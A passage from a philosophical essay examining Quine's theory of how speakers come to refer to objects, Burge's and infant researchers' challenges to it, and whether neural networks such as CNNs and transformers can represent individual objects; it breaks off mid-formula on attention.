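Quine therefore separates receptual similarity, the physical likeness between patterns of stimulation, from perceptual similarity, which he defines by behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Willard Van Orman Quine* explain the definition. Suppose a child has learned one response to patterns physically like B and another to patterns physically like C. A new pattern, A, is perceptually more similar to B than to C if it produces the response learned for B rather than the one learned for C.

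A child can group the same things in several ways. In Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), a child learning "ball" treats a red ball as closer to a green ball than to a red kerchief. When she is learning "red", she treats the red ball as closer to the red kerchief. She therefore learns similarity in some respect.

The definition is close to a definition of discrimination. It doesn't mention language, and it fits the pigeons that pecked at pictures of trees as well as it fits a child. It also describes only behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An explanation of why the child groups things as she does would have to come from her nervous system.

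### Sentences learned as wholes

A child's first words are responses to these groups of stimulations. Quine treats the words as short sentences and calls them observation sentences. A speaker can accept or reject an observation sentence immediately, based only on what is stimulating her senses, and every competent speaker present would give the same verdict. "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit" qualify. "There's milk in the refrigerator" doesn't qualify when the door is closed, because the verdict then depends on memory. An angler's "I just felt a nibble" doesn't qualify either, because the people beside him can't feel the nibble.

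This definition is an idealisation. Someone who knows that the rabbit on the lawn is a decoy will reject "That's a rabbit", even though her eyes receive the same light as everyone else's. Quine also struggled for decades with the requirement that speakers agree, as Kemp (2022) recounts in *Observation Sentences Revisited*. At first he relied on different speakers having the same stimulations, but no two people share receptors or have them in the same layout. He eventually concluded that natural selection has given people standards of similarity that mostly match, so two witnesses can agree about rabbits even if their nervous systems work quite differently.

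Quine insists that a child can learn these sentences as wholes. When she first says "That's a rabbit", "rabbit" is just some of the sentence's syllables and doesn't yet name an animal on its own. Later she meets the word in other sentences, such as "Rabbits are mammals", and can then reinterpret the first sentence word by word. A philosopher who starts from the word has already assumed that the child is naming things, which is the point in dispute.

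An interpretability researcher makes the same assumption if she labels a unit "rabbit" and then reads the label as the name of an animal. Her observations would equally support "it's rabbiting here", understood in the same way as "it's raining here".

The philosopher P. F. Strawson called sentences like "It's raining here" and "There's snow there" feature-placing, because they report that a feature such as rain or snow is present at some place without picking out any individual thing. Han (2009), in *Feature-Placing Sentences and the Canonical Scheme*, illustrates the difference with two uses of "It's cold". When someone says this about the weather, it makes no sense to reply "What is cold?", since "it" is there only because an English sentence needs a subject. The same question has an answer when the speaker is talking about a poker.

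### The ball and the sunshine

Quine holds that a ball is like the weather to a child who has only observation sentences. She sees a ball in the morning and a ball in the afternoon, just as she feels sunshine at both times. Asking whether it is the same ball makes no more sense to her than asking whether it is the same sunbeam. An adult may not know whether it is the same ball, but she understands the question.

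Quine had made the point in 1960. Adults think of a mother as one body that comes and goes, of red as scattered over many things, and of water as a kind of stuff. An infant doesn't make these distinctions and greets all three in the same way: "Hello! more mama, more red, more water."

The infant does not yet grasp what Quine calls divided reference. To use "apple" as adults do, she has to know how much counts as one apple and where another begins. She doesn't need to know this for "water", because water added to water is just more water. The difference is in the words, not the stuff. "Shoe", "pair of shoes" and "footwear" all apply to the same stuff, but twenty matching shoes make ten pairs, while "footwear" provides no unit for counting them.

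Plurals are weak evidence that a child has divided reference. She may say "apples" whenever she sees a heap of them but mean apple in heaps, much as "slush" means snow in a certain state. She could make the same mistake with "blocks" and "balls" without anyone noticing. Quine thinks people could detect it only in conversations that use phrases such as "same apple", "another apple" and "not that apple". Likewise, if an image model captions one photograph "apple" and another "apples", we learn only that it can tell lone apples from heaps.

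Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world*, quotes a 1969 passage in which Quine says that a child must master this pattern of use before she can talk about objects in general.

Quine imagines that a child might begin by learning "same person" as a response to pairs of glimpses, accepting it for Mama followed by Mama and for Daddy followed by Daddy, but not for Mama followed by Daddy. He admits that the example is unrealistic. It is also only a beginning, because a child who had learned nothing more would say "same person" of her mother followed by her mother's identical twin.

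### From the same scene to the same part of the scene

Speakers start to go beyond feature-placing when they combine observation sentences. "There's a pebble here and there's blue here" is true of a white pebble beside a blue flower, but "This pebble is blue" is false there because it requires the blue to cover the pebble. Quine calls this tighter combination predication and sees it as the earliest hint of objects.

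The same contrast appears in generalisations. Quine calls a sentence of the form "Whenever this, that" an observation categorical if both halves are observation sentences. He uses these sentences to explain how theories are tested against evidence, because an observer can refute one by finding a case of "this" without "that". For example, a single sunrise without birdsong refutes "When the sun comes up, the birds sing". Quine calls this observation categorical "free" because the birds can be anywhere in the scene.

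Quine's example of a focal categorical is "When a willow grows at the water's edge, it leans over the water." Suppose three willows grow at the water's edge, and one leans over the water while the other two lean away. The sentence "When a willow grows at the water's edge, a willow leans over the water" is then true. But the two that lean away make Quine's sentence false, because "it" has to be the same willow that grows at the edge.

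A child need not notice this difference at first. When she learns "raven", the raven is usually in the middle of the scene, and so is the black. So she will expect black whenever there is a raven, whether or not she takes the black to belong to the raven. The two expectations differ only in an unusual scene, such as a white raven beside a black cat. Quine thinks children grasp the distinction gradually. Anyone testing which of the two a child or a network has learned needs unusual scenes, because typical ones fit both.

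According to Quine, reification begins with focal categoricals. Bodies first appear in a speaker's talk as the places where several observation sentences apply together, as "willow", "at the water's edge" and "leaning" do at one tree.

### One white cat

Another of Quine's examples combines four features: "A white cat is facing a dog and bristling." A speaker who had only the word "and" could report each feature separately. In logical notation, where ∃x means "there is something, x, such that" and ∧ means "and", this gives

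$$\exists x\,\text{Cat}(x)\;\land\;\exists x\,\text{White}(x)\;\land\;\exists x\,\text{FacesDog}(x)\;\land\;\exists x\,\text{Bristles}(x)$$

Each ∃x starts afresh, so this could be true of four different things. Quine's sentence needs a single ∃x that covers all four features:

$$\exists x\,\big[\text{Cat}(x)\land\text{White}(x)\land\text{FacesDog}(x)\land\text{Bristles}(x)\big]$$

The speaker uses a shared variable to attribute all the features to the same animal, which is called binding the features. In Quine's terms, the speaker has posited an object, the cat.

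The separate claims already go beyond what a child who only places features can say. As Han points out, the "it" of "it's raining" isn't a variable, because there is nothing it could stand for. The child's report would be closer to "It's catting, whiting, dog-facing and bristling here."

Quine accepts that someone could learn this one sentence as a separate response to the whole situation, if white cats bristled at dogs often enough. But people can understand an unlimited number of equally unlikely sentences. With 50 kinds of animal, 10 colours, 50 kinds of animal to face and 20 postures, a speaker could describe 500,000 situations using only 130 learned elements. She needs a systematic way to combine the elements, and the shared variable provides one.

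Quine took this idea from Donald Davidson's work on adverbs. In *Eventos y reificación*, a Spanish translation of an essay on events, he applies it to a sentence with no obvious object: "It erupted brilliantly, noisily and disastrously." If we reported an eruption, something bright, something noisy and something disastrous separately, we would lose the connection between them. Davidson's method treats the eruption as an object x, which is bright, noisy and disastrous. An object in this sense need not be something a person could pick up. Speakers posit objects when joining their reports with "and" would connect them too loosely.

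### Two scenes with the same inventory

An invented example shows what a system loses if it records features without binding them. Suppose the system has seven detectors, each of which outputs 1 if its feature appears anywhere in the picture and 0 otherwise. In scene A, a white, bristling cat faces a black, relaxed dog. In scene B, a black, relaxed cat faces a white, bristling dog.

| Detector or claim | Scene A | Scene B |
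|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 1 | 1 |
| Bristling | 1 | 1 |
| Relaxed | 1 | 1 |
| Facing a dog | 1 | 1 |
| Separate claims: there is a cat, something white, something facing a dog and something bristling | True | True |
| Shared variable: one thing is a cat, white, facing a dog and bristling | True | False |

The readings are identical, although Quine's sentence is true in A and false in B. More processing can't help, however clever it is. If r(A) is the list of readings for scene A and F is anything a later stage might compute from the list, then

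$$r(A)=r(B)\;\Rightarrow\;F(r(A))=F(r(B))$$

The system has lost the information that distinguishes the scenes before the later stage begins. Better detectors wouldn't help either, because all seven are already correct, and each could have a perfect discrimination score, ρ = 1, for its own feature.

The number of scenes that share an inventory also grows quickly. If the cat and the dog differ in k respects, such as colour and posture, there are 2<sup>k</sup> ways to distribute the properties between them, all with the same list of readings. Two respects give four scenes, and ten give 1,024.

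One remedy is to record where each feature is. If the cat is on the left in both scenes, "white on the left" and "bristling on the left" are true only in A. This is enough for Quine's sentence, which requires only that the features fall on the same part of the scene. Quine says that a cat that existed only for the moment would be enough. Sorting features by place is harder if the cat stands in front of the dog, because the two then overlap in the picture.

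A researcher can use pairs of scenes like these to test a network. If a later response reliably distinguishes A from B, the network has kept more than a list of features. She would have to rule out a detector for the particular combination "white cat", for example by testing colours and animals that have never appeared together in the network's inputs.

### The cat that has to last

The features in the bristling example are all present at once. To show why speakers need lasting objects, Quine uses the claim that a cat that eats a spoiled fish and sickens will avoid fish from then on. With the times written in, it becomes

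$$\forall x\,\forall t\,\big[\,\text{Cat}(x)\land\text{SickFromFish}(x,t)\;\rightarrow\;\forall t'\,(t'>t\rightarrow\text{AvoidsFish}(x,t'))\,\big]$$

where ∀x means "for everything, x", the arrow means "if ... then", and SickFromFish(x, t) means that x has eaten a spoiled fish and sickened by time t. The variable x occurs on both sides of the main arrow, so the cat that avoids fish later has to be the cat that was ill earlier. If "a cat avoids fish" were an independent sentence, any cat would do.

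Suppose a tabby eats a bad herring on Monday and gets ill. On Thursday, a tabby that looks exactly the same eats a fresh herring from the same bowl. This refutes the claim if it is the same cat, but not if it is her sister, who was never ill. The visible features are the same either way, so even a complete record of them for both days doesn't settle whether the claim is false.

Recording places doesn't solve this problem, because cats move. Someone who had followed the tabby continuously since Monday would know the answer, but people usually have to infer it. Quine gives the example of whether the penny in his pocket is the one that was there last week. To decide, he would have to reconstruct where he had been, which clothes he had worn and what he had bought, and choose the simplest account that fits. He concludes that full reification of bodies over time is theoretical. It depends on a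 general picture of how things persist and move, which observation sentences and categoricals can't supply.

### Pronouns and variables

Many objects people talk about don't persist through time as a cat does. For example, mathematicians say that some prime number is even, but it makes no sense to ask whether the number 2 has been there since last week. Quine therefore wanted a more general sign of reification, and he chose the pronoun. The "it" in the willow sentence and the "she" in "a cat sickened, and she now avoids fish" both refer back to something the speaker has already introduced. In logical notation, variables such as x play this role, which is why Quine says that "to be is to be the value of a variable."

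Names may look like a better sign, since they seem to attach directly to things. But a child can call out "Fido" whenever the dog appears, just as she calls out "Rain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with saying that if a dog is barking then it is hungry, where "it" has to be that very dog. A speaker can also do without names if she has variables. "Fido barks" is equivalent to

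$$\exists x\,(x=\text{Fido}\land\text{Barks}(x))$$

and Quine then treats "= Fido" as a single description that is true of one dog. The name has disappeared, but the sentence is still about the dog. Names can't replace variables in the same way, because most apples and rabbits don't have names, and people still make claims about all of them.

In *The Roots of Reference*, Quine (1973) lists what a child has to master to speak of objects, including the words "same", "another", "that" and "it" and the plural ending. A child who knows only observation sentences has none of these. She can't learn them one at a time because each depends on the others, so she "scrambles up an intellectual chimney" by pressing against several sides at once. The book's account of variables begins with relative clauses. From "Ann mended the bicycle" a child learns to say "the bicycle that Ann mended", where "that"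 stands in for "the bicycle". The phrase describes a thing x such that Ann mended x.

Much of this is conjecture, as Quine acknowledges. He offers no experiments to show that children go through these stages in this order. The logical points don't depend on the order, though. However a child learns to speak, a conjunction of separate reports can't say that one white cat is bristling. (Even a full set of pronouns doesn't settle which objects a speaker refers to, according to Quine's separate argument from proxy functions, which reassign the objects one for one without disturbing the evidence.)

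### Infants, dogs and balls

Quine discusses three cases in which creatures without pronouns behave as if they were keeping track of objects. In one, an infant watches something move steadily behind a screen and expects it to come out on the other side. Quine replies that this happens within the specious present, the short stretch of time that a person experiences as now. The infant expects a feature that is already present to continue, and she need not represent a thing that exists while it is out of sight. This reply is less convincing the longer the thing stays hidden, and Quine doesn't say how long it can stay hidden before the reply fails.

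Another example is a dog recognising its owner after an absence, which it can do by responding to a distinctive smell or some other trait. If only one person has that smell, the response will always pick out the right person, whether or not the dog represents her as someone who went away and came back. Two indistinguishable balls make a better test because the dog has no such trait to tell them apart.

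Quine concedes more in the case of a dog looking for its ball. He suggests that a dog that has recently seen a ball disappear in one direction may not settle for a similar ball at an unlikely distance. If the balls look and smell the same, the dog must be distinguishing them by where they have been. Quine allows that some animals may, to some extent, tell bodies apart in this indirect way. But the case isn't decisive, because a habit of searching near where something disappeared could produce the same behaviour.

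Quine also left room for something similar in children. He wrote that, without clearer criteria, one can scarcely say how far a child grasps the identity of objects before she masters words like "apple". The examples of the dog and the child make it harder to treat pronouns as the only evidence of reification, but they don't affect the claim that recognising a feature again is not enough for reification.

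### What it takes to attribute objects to a system

Describing another creature's mind in terms of objects is often harmless. Quine is willing to say that a cat believes a mouse is in there. The speaker chooses those words by imagining what she would say in the cat's position. An observer could equally say that Tom sees a bowl, its surface or its front half. She says "bowl" because, likewise, that is what she would say in his place. Saying "the network sees a dog" can be harmless too, as long as everyone remembers that the speaker supplied the noun.

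A researcher who means more than this has to identify what in the system functions as "same", "another" and "it". Quine applies a similar standard to people. If a language is so unlike ours that nobody can find a reasonable translation for "there is", he thinks we have no grounds for saying that its speakers hold any view about which objects exist.

For the kennel network that has to make sure each dog gets one dose of medicine, the researcher could begin with two scenes that contain the same breeds and conditions. One has a limping spaniel beside a sleeping terrier, and the other has a sleeping spaniel beside a limping terrier. If only the limping dog needs a painkiller, the network has to connect the limp with the right dog.

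She could then use two spaniels that look the same. The dosed one leaves through the left gate and the other through the right, into separate yards with no other exit. When a spaniel comes back through the right gate, the network should give it a dose. The simple rule "dose whatever comes through the right gate" would also pass this test, so she would need to change the layout and let the dogs swap yards in view of the camera. She should also try cats, trolleys and things the network has never seen, because a variable can stand for any of them.

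A network can pass the test without having a unit for "same dog". Quine thought two children could end up with identical English despite very different wiring in their brains, and two networks that keep track of dogs equally well could also differ in their wiring. By Quine's own strict standard, passing might still not be enough for reference. Kemp explains that, for Quine, a creature with only observation sentences and categoricals would not fully refer to anything, because full reference requires pronouns or variables and criteria of identity. Philosophers disagree about whether something simpler would be enough.

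Having a concept is a separate matter from referring to objects. Adults have the concept of water by almost any criterion, although the word "water" doesn't divide its reference. A system that only placed features could meet much of Sellars's inferential criterion by inferring "animal here" from "dog here" and ruling out "cat" in the same spot. It could also meet Allen's criterion by detecting and correcting its own mistakes about where there is dog, without distinguishing one dog from two. Evans's generality constraint requires more, because someone who thinks that Rex is hungry and Fido is asleep is thinking about two individuals. Whether a network can have the concept of a dog without representing dogs as objects therefore depends on the criterion.

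Conversely, a tracking system could follow one moving thing through a crowd and distinguish it from others that look exactly like it, without classifying it as a dog, a child or a suitcase.

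## Whether representing objects requires pronouns, identity and quantifiers

By Quine's strict standard, a system without pronouns or variables doesn't refer to a suitcase, even if it can follow that suitcase through a group of identical ones. One main objection is that Quine's account of how children come to meet the standard relies at each stage on an ability to pick out objects, which is what he set out to explain. The other, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, is that the standard is far too high, because infants and many animals perceive objects without language.

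### Whether Quine assumes what he wants to explain

Gilbert Harman made a complaint of the first kind in his 1975 review of *The Roots of Reference*. Later critics have developed it for each stage of the book's account.

At one stage, a child learns nouns such as "dog", which tell a speaker what counts as one dog. Philosophers call these nouns sortals. According to Quine, a child learns "Fido" because different views of Fido resemble each other. She then learns "dog" because the group of Fido views resembles the groups of views of Laika and other dogs. The critics object that resemblance doesn't group views by individual dog. Two black dogs lying on a lawn can look more alike than one dog does lying down and then standing up. A child who went by resemblance alone might form one group for lying dogs and another for standing dogs, and "dog" would cover those groups just as well. She could also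 group red things by shade, and on the same account "red" would be a noun for counting shades.

Quine also relies on pointing, as when an adult points twice at a dog and says "same dog". But the child learns the intended lesson only if she already takes the adult to be pointing at the same animal both times.

The critics raise a similar problem about bodies. Quine calls people "body-minded", meaning that they readily notice the continuity in how a thing looks as it moves, turns or changes colour, but he doesn't count this as reference. The critics reply that seeing something move means taking it to be the same thing in a new place, and that without this there would only be a changing pattern.

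This is less convincing, because a visual system can register movement without representing anything that lasts. A motion detector in an insect's eye does so by comparing the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier. An infant's visual system could follow her mother across a room by a more elaborate version of the same process, and "one person moving" would then be the observer's description rather than something the infant represents. The objection does show that Quine relies heavily on an ability he hardly describes.

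The critics are on firmer ground with variables. A child who can say "I bought Fido" learns to say "Fido is a thing x such that I bought x". Quine treats these as two forms of the same sentence, but their logical structures differ:

$$\text{Bought}(\text{I},\text{Fido})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exists x\,\big(x=\text{Fido}\land\text{Bought}(\text{I},x)\big)$$

The longer one contains an identity sign. Quine could answer that the child doesn't need to understand identity yet, because she has only learned to exchange one string of words for another. But that answer doesn't work once she uses variables to say that all dogs are animals ("for any x, if x is a dog, x is an animal"). This sentence has no name to put back in place of x, and most dogs don't have names. She needs some idea of the things that x can stand for. Quine took the namelessness of apples and rabbits as a sign that variables stand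 for objects and not for words. That describes what variables do for someone who has mastered them, but it doesn't explain how a child who couldn't already represent objects could master them.

If the critics are right about variables, children can already single out objects before they learn grammar, and grammar extends that ability. The obvious candidate for this earlier ability is tracking objects through space and time.

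### Burge on perception

Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) starts from perception instead of language. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge distinguishes sharply between perception and mere sensory registration. An amoeba registers light, and the light that reaches it can explain what it does. Perception has to solve a harder problem, because many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the retina. For example, a small ball nearby and a large ball far away can project the same image.

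Burge's mark of perception is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same even when the stimulation it causes varies greatly. A person with size constancy sees a friend walking away as staying the same height, although the friend's image on the retina shrinks. With colour constancy, a lemon looks yellow both at noon and under a lamp. Burge holds that constancies are enough for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

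According to Burge, a perceptual state has one element that picks out a particular thing and another that attributes a property or kind to that thing. The state can be accurate or inaccurate, but it isn't a sentence or a judgement. The perceiver doesn't need to know the principles behind it, and the visual system follows those principles without representing them, much as the planets follow Kepler's laws.

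Burge thinks Quine is wrong to require that someone grasp the general conditions for being the same ball or a different ball before she can represent a ball. According to the review, this criticism is devastating for Quine's views as a theory of perception, but Quine was mainly writing about reference in language. He also anticipated some of Burge's points, for instance by tracing people's inborn standards of similarity to natural selection. So part of the dispute is about which achievement should be called "reference". The part that matters here is whether a creature without language can treat two things that look alike as separate things.

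Colour, size and shape constancy alone don't settle whether vision represents objects, because they are about a property staying the same. Two identical lemons have the same colour under any lamp, so colour constancy doesn't distinguish one from the other. The review points out that Burge's list of what vision represents consists mostly of properties such as shape, colour and motion. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed in 1988 that people pick out objects by a more central process that begins where perception ends. Burge replies with cases in which vision picks out objects by itself.

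What counts as a constancy is also disputed. A salmon finds its way back to its home stream partly by smell, although the chemicals reaching it keep changing. Burge denies that this is perception because, as far as anyone knows, no state of the salmon's sense of smell gives the direction and distance of a source. The reviewer disagrees. The salmon picks a stable odour out of a shifting mixture and uses it to guide the movement of its whole body, which looks like a different kind of constancy from those in vision.

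### Infants and hidden objects

Experiments with infants test the claim about lookalike objects more directly. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, showed four-month-olds a stage with two narrow screens separated by a gap. In one version, a cylinder passed behind the first screen, crossed the gap in full view and passed behind the second. In the other, a cylinder went behind the first screen and stopped. Two seconds later an identical cylinder came out from behind the second screen, and nothing appeared in the gap. Adults report one object in the first version and two in the second.

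Infants look less and less at a repeated event, then longer at something new. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the screens and showed them either one cylinder or two. Infants who had seen one continuous path should look longer at two cylinders, and infants who had seen the broken path should look longer at one.

The first experiment had 24 infants, eight of whom saw no screens beforehand. On a logarithmic scale, the preference for the two-cylinder display was 0.33 after the continuous path, 0.15 for those eight infants and −0.19 after the broken path. One weakness was that the single cylinder in the test crossed the middle of the stage, just as the continuous one had. A second experiment, with 47 infants, corrected this, and the preferences were 0.42, 0.19 and 0.07, in the same order.

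The two kinds of path produced reliably different results both times. But the comparisons with infants who had seen no earlier event were unstable, so Spelke and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about how many objects the infants saw in either version. The experiments show that an unbroken path matters to four-month-old infants, but not that the infants counted two objects.

Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, ran a similar test with 24 ten-month-olds. They then used a single wide screen and 48 more infants to test whether infants can also use what an object looks like to judge how many objects there are. A toy duck came out on one side of the screen and went back, then a foam ball did the same on the other side. Adults conclude that at least two things are behind the screen. The table gives the infants' average looking times when the screen was removed.

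| What the infants had seen | Looking at one object | Looking at two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Two screens, identical toys, nothing crossing the gap | 9.3 s | 7.5 s |
| Two screens, no toys coming out (same infants) | 3.8 s | 4.7 s |
| One screen, two different toys coming out in turn | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| One screen, no toys coming out (other infants) | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |

With two screens, the infants looked longer at the single toy, as if something was missing. With one screen and two different toys, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer at two objects, which infants preferred anyway. When the researchers first brought out the duck and the ball together for about three seconds, infants no longer showed such a strong preference for two.

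Xu and Carey infer that ten-month-olds have a general notion of a physical object, which they apply using place and path, but don't yet use kinds such as duck and ball to decide how many objects there are. By 12 months, infants passed the test with different toys. Xu, Carey and Welch (1999), in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, found the same change with a different method, showing infants a toy duck on a toy car, or a cup on a shoe. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two objects only if they had seen one part move independently, while 12-month-olds could use kind alone.

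Quine's reply about the specious present is hard to believe for Spelke's displays, because the reported speeds and pauses imply that each cylinder stayed out of sight for about ten seconds while the other made its trip.

A better reply on Quine's behalf is that the infants kept track of features at places. They had seen cylinder go behind the left screen and cylinder go behind the right one, so they expected cylinder in both places. They could do this without thinking of two individuals, just as they could expect it to be wet in two corners of a garden.

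Feature tracking explains the two-screen results fairly well, but Xu and Carey's results with the duck and the ball count against it. An infant who tracked features would have seen duck go behind the screen and ball go behind the screen. When only a duck was there at the end, she should have noticed that the ball feature was missing and looked longer. Ten-month-olds failed this test, but did better once they had seen two things in two places at once. These results fit the view that infants register how many things there are before they make use of what those things are.

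This depends on how one interprets the failure, though. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suggest that the task is hard because infants have to compare two events, one with the screen and one without. Infants might be able to use appearance in a simpler task. In that case, the failure is weak evidence about how they represent objects.

Newer work gives categories a larger role without involving words. Lin and colleagues (2024) tested 96 infants aged 14 months with two objects that differed only in their features. The infants succeeded if they had earlier seen one object hold the other up, which let them categorize one as the support and the other as the object it supported. Another 96 infants, aged nine months, succeeded after seeing each object in a row of similar shapes, such as blocks or cylinders. This partly supports Quine, because sorting things into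 kinds helps infants to count them. But the infants could do this sorting after simply watching the objects, well before they could have mastered "same", "another" and "it".

On balance, the infant studies suggest that pronouns probably aren't necessary for telling one object from another. They don't show that infants can do everything that pronouns make possible, such as wondering whether a penny is the same one they saw last week.

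### Lopes on "half-entities"

Quine's argument has also been used against neural networks. Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, argues that deep convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the 2010s, can't represent objects, only what Quine called "half-entities", which are bundles of similarity with no answer to whether one is the same as another. Lopes quotes an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in which a network recognises pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter very accurately but treats them "as a category of similar pictures", without representing Jeter as an individual.

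The argument begins with the theory, held by empiricists such as John Locke, that people form general concepts by noticing what several things have in common and leaving out the differences. From a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle, someone could form the concepts *red* and *triangle*. The empiricists never described a mechanism for leaving out the differences. In 2018, the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed that convolutional networks contain one, an operation called max-pooling.

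A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as a vertical edge. Max-pooling takes one filter's responses at several neighbouring positions and passes on only the largest. If the responses are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, it passes on 0.9. If the edge moves by one position and the responses become 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, it still passes on 0.9. The next layer therefore receives the information that there is an edge, but not its exact position.

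Lopes accepts Buckner's account and turns it against the networks. If they work as the empiricists thought minds work, then the classic objections to the empiricists apply to them too. One comes from Edmund Husserl's *Logical Investigations*. Any object belongs to many "circles of similars", and something has to distinguish one circle from another. Call the red triangle A, the red square B and the green triangle C. The regress argument then goes as follows:

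1. A resembles B in one respect (being red-like) and C in another (being triangle-like).
2. For the network, the respect in which A resembles B consists in similarity to similarities among its earlier inputs.
3. The same goes for the respect in which A resembles C.
4. Those earlier similarities consist in turn in similarity to others.
5. This continues without end, so the network never arrives at a respect that is strictly the same from case to case.

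The circularity argument draws on Husserl and on Jerry Fodor, who held that similarity of content presupposes identity of content but not the reverse.

1. Every concept has an identical content that recurs whenever someone uses it.
2. Empiricists and convolutional networks build the contents of all concepts out of similarities between individual things.
3. Similarity presupposes identity, because things are alike only in some respect, and that respect must be the same in both.
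4. So every explanation of conceptual content by similarity is circular.

Lopes concludes that a network needs a second system with symbols, an identity sign and quantifiers. This would be what Fodor calls a language of thought, an inner code whose symbols combine according to rules, as words do. The statistical part would learn what cats tend to look like, and when it got close enough, it would trigger the symbol CAT. Like Burge, Lopes doesn't think that representing objects depends on speaking a language. But Lopes does require something inside the system to serve the function Quine gave to pronouns and variables.

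### Where the regress stops

Husserl is right that bare similarity between two things doesn't determine the respect in which they are alike. We can write each figure as a pair of numbers, one for how red it is and one for how triangular. A is (1, 1), B is (1, 0) and C is (0, 1). The distance from A to both B and C is 1. Someone who knew only the distances couldn't tell that A and B are alike in colour.

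But a network doesn't only have distances. It also has weights, and a unit with the weights w = (1, 0) computes

$$w\cdot A=1,\qquad w\cdot B=1,\qquad w\cdot C=0$$

One unit groups the two red figures, and another, with the weights (0, 1), groups the two triangles. The weights determine the respect in which a unit groups figures, and they stay the same from one image to the next. So premise 2 of the regress argument is false of a trained network. Earlier inputs helped to cause the weights, but the unit doesn't compare a new image with those inputs. Similarly, a thermometer's maker may have marked its scale by putting it in ice and then in boiling water, but the ice isn't needed later to measure someone's temperature.

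A network doesn't need a prior concept of red for training to make it group things by colour. Whether or not the images are labelled, the explanation ends with a cause, the error that training reduces by adjusting the weights. Labels come from people who could already tell red from green, so a network trained on them depends on its teachers, as a child does, but this doesn't start a regress. A network that learns to predict missing parts of an image has no such labels, and it comes to respond to colour if colour helps with the predictions.

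Premise 3 of the circularity argument conflates stating the respect in which two things are alike with responding to that likeness. A theorist who states the respect has to name it, and so uses the concept of it. But a system can respond in the same way to things that are alike in that respect without having the concept. The metal strip in a thermostat bends equally in two equally cold rooms, although nothing in the thermostat represents temperature as the respect in which the rooms are alike.

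Lopes could answer that such a unit responds only to what is red-like. It might give an orange square 0.7, whereas the concept *red* is supposed to be exact. That is a fair point about what the unit represents, but it is another form of the familiar problem of horses and cows at night. The unit responds to a single, stable respect in which things are alike, though "red" may not be the right name for it.

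The proposed remedy has the same difficulty. When the statistical part triggers the symbol CAT, something has to make the symbol mean *cat* rather than *cat-like*. Fodor answers that a dependable causal connection "locks" the symbol to the property of being a cat. If such a connection can give a symbol its content, it's hard to see why it couldn't also give content to a direction in a network's activation space.

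### Whether concepts need identical content

The remaining premise is that a concept has identical content for everyone who has it. Fodor considered this non-negotiable, because two people can agree or disagree about cats only if they have the same concept of a cat. Paul Churchland held that similar concepts are enough. He took a concept to be a point in a network's activation space, and its content to depend largely on its position relative to the network's other concepts.

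Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons or connections, so no two people would have a point in the same place. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 1998 with a way of comparing networks of different sizes. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, goes through an example. One network has a single hidden unit and represents three things as 0, 50 and 100. Another has two hidden units and represents them as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The points can't be compared directly, but the distances within each network can:

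| Pair | Distance in the one-unit network | Distance in the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.91, so the networks arrange the three things in roughly the same way, though with only three distances a high correlation is easy to get by chance. Laakso and Cottrell then trained networks to sort colours into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In one experiment the networks received the colours in four different codes, and in another they had between one and ten hidden units. The correlations were very high in both experiments.

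Fodor might object that the method presupposes identity, since the researcher has to know that A in one network corresponds to A in the other. She does have to know this, but she knows it because she showed both networks the same colour sample, which doesn't presuppose that the networks share any content.

It is harder to say what a high score means. Methods of this kind have multiplied since then, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing measures and no agreement on what makes two systems alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that one popular method, which also compares patterns of similarity, can mislead researchers about mechanism. Calvo Garzon adds that two networks could match in their internal relations while people read them as referring to different things. A score of 0.91 therefore supports the claim that two networks sort colours alike much more strongly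 than the claim that they share a concept.

Similar content is probably enough for most purposes between two people. A botanist and a child can talk about the same tree although they would draw the boundary of "tree" in different places. Lopes's premise is more plausible within one chain of reasoning. Suppose a system treats two directions as the same concept whenever their cosine similarity is at least 0.8, and three directions lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The first and second have a similarity of 0.87, and so do the second and third, but the first and third have only 0.5. The system could start with *red* and, by moving from each direction to its neighbour, end with something quite different. This can't happen with identity, because if a = b and b = c, then a = c.

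That is a reason for a reasoning system to have some units that recur exactly, but not a reason to think neural networks can't have them. A language model that writes out its reasoning produces a discrete token at every step, and "red" is the same token each time it appears, although the model's activation for it changes with the context.

Even if every premise were true, the arguments would not establish Lopes's conclusion about objects. They concern whether a concept has the same content from one use to the next, whereas re-identification concerns whether a dog is the same dog from one day to the next. A system could have an exact symbol DOG and use it only to report that there is dog here, as people report rain. It would have all the identity of content that Fodor asks for, but it could not represent whether Monday's spaniel and Friday's are the same dog. Quine's demand for an apparatus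 of identity is about individuals, so Lopes's regress doesn't address it.

### From pooling to attention

Max-pooling is also a narrow basis for a claim about neural networks in general. Some convolutional networks do without it, and it has no role in the standard design of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer relies on an operation called attention, in which each token takes in information from other tokens. To decide how much to take from token j, a token computes

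$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

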